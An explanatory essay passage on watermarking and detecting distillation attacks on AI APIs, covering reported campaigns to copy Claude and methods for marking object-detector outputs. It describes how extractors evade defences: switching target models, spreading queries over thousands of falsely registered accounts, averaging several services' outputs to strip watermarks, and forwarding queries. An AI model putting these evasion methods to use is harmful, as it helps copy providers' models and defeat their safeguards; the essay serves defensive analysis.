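A watermark might also stay effective for longer than deliberately poor answers. CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial* reports that, according to Anthropic, Z.AI tried to distil Claude Fable 5, found that the safeguards were degrading its attacks, and switched to an older Claude model and another company's model. Watermarking through small changes to bounding boxes hardly affects a copy's mAP50, so an attacker who monitors quality has less reason to switch to another model.

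### Can a provider spot the attacker?

The language-model companies now report considerable success at identifying attackers, which Koda and Morikawa assumed an API server couldn't do reliably. In October, Anthropic said its new safeguards had cut the amount of reasoning that distillers extract from Claude by 90–99%, with a false-positive rate below 0.1%, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes an internal test in which automated attackers tried to recover a model's hidden reasoning. On average, 54.0% of the attacks worked on GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, compared with 0.2% on GPT-6.2 Astra, which has newer ones.

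These figures mostly concern hidden reasoning, which a provider can withhold while still answering the question. A detector can't withhold its boxes in the same way, because users need them and they are also the data an attacker would train a copy on. Anthropic expects attackers and defenders to keep adapting to each other, and says it hasn't yet seen a very sophisticated, persistent attempt to get around its defences.

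The scale also differs: the attack on detectors in *MEAOD* needed 10,000 queries, while Alibaba's campaign had about 15,000 times as many exchanges. The advisory's warning signs include use around the clock and new subscriptions that quickly reach their limits. Spread over a month, 10,000 queries come to about 14 an hour, which many ordinary businesses would exceed. The laboratory assumption may therefore still be realistic for a small attack on a vision service, even though it no longer fits the largest language-model campaigns.

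### Thousands of accounts

DAWN's designers calculated that it could withstand an attacker with 35 accounts on the 256-class object classifier. The campaigns in Anthropic's February statement used about 24,000 accounts, averaging about 670 exchanges per account. DAWN normally alters 0.027% of that classifier's answers, and at that rate most of the accounts would receive no altered answers.

The provider could recover the evidence by combining the records of accounts it has linked through payments or timing. All 16 million exchanges would contain about 4,300 altered answers. This works only if the accounts are linked correctly, which the operators make difficult. One network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. The combined record would then include altered answers that the copy was never trained on, which would lower the match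 rate.

Stricter registration, which Szyller and colleagues suggested as a remedy, also looks less promising now that Anthropic reports that proxy services open accounts with false identities and stolen credit cards.

Bounding-box watermarking and marks trained into a model avoid this problem because every account receives the same mark, so the owner doesn't need a long record for each account.

Some developers train their models on other people's conversations with a provider's model, which they buy from a reseller. The provider's traffic records then point to the reseller or its unsuspecting customers, so a watermark may be better evidence of where the training data came from. But a watermark can't show how the developer obtained the data or whether the developer ever agreed to the provider's terms.

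### Answers from several models

In most of the laboratory tests, the copy learns from one target model. The companies named in the advisory drew on several American models, and some route requests centrally across providers, so only a small share of the training data may carry any one provider's mark. The word-choice mark of He and colleagues was still detectable when 10% of the data came from the marked API, but Koda and Morikawa didn't test such mixtures for object detectors.

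Mixing could damage the watermark more if the attacker sends each input to several services. Suppose three detectors draw a 100-pixel-wide box around the same car, and one provider enlarges its box by 5%. Averaging the three widths gives 101.7 pixels, so only a third of the enlargement remains. Taking the median removes it entirely, though real detectors' boxes would also differ for other reasons. A majority vote would remove many of DAWN's wrong labels. At the API prices quoted earlier, sending 10,000 photographs to three services would cost $30–60.

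Developers also process answers before using them. The Shanghai researchers selected o1's answers and translated them with GPT-4o mini to make 10,750 bilingual examples. A watermark based on o1's choice of English words would have little chance of surviving translation into Chinese. In a 2025 paper, Alibaba researchers refined and scored answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4o before training smaller Qwen models on them. Such filtering may remove odd answers even when developers aren't looking for a watermark.

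### Later stages of training

Companies often continue training an existing model on distilled data. The advisory says that Moonshot used American models for both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores given to its own answers.

According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against set criteria. A model trained on those grades doesn't have to imitate Claude's wording, so a watermark in the wording would not pass directly to that model. The provider would have to put the watermark in the grades.

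A mark learned at an early stage of training also has to survive the later stages. Fine-tuning pushed DAWN's success rate below its threshold in the large classifiers. Koda and Morikawa fine-tuned their detectors on too little data for the results to show what happens when a company keeps training a copy for months.

The target model can also change during an extraction campaign. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A provider that trains watermarks into its models would therefore need to mark each release, ideally with the same trigger. Bounding-box watermarking makes the trigger easier to reuse, because the trigger depends on a separate feature extractor that the provider can keep when the detector changes.

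### Open weights, private models and forwarded questions

Many leading Chinese models have open weights, so anyone can download and run them. This makes testing much easier than in the usual laboratory set-up. The owner can run any number of secret inputs without paying for queries, and read the full scores even if the developer's API returns only labels. The developer can't recognise the test and change the answers.

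Open weights also make a positive result harder to interpret. Other companies can build on the published model without querying the original service, and they may inherit its watermark. The test would then show where a model came from, but not which company copied it. The watermark might not last through many such steps, since DAWN's watermark largely disappeared from second copies of its large classifiers.

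When a company keeps its copy in-house, a watermark test is impossible and the provider has only its traffic records.

A rival's public API can also mislead the owner by forwarding test photographs to the owner's own API. Anthropic reports that some companies secretly forwarded their users' questions to Claude and kept the answers for training. If a rival vision service did the same, the owner's API would enlarge the boxes around trigger objects, the rival would return those boxes to the tester, and the test would appear to find a perfect copy even if the rival had trained none. The owner could check its own logs for the test photographs, but might miss them if a reseller had altered them or sent them through another cloud service. If the owner can download the rival's weights, it can run the model offline and rule out forwarding.
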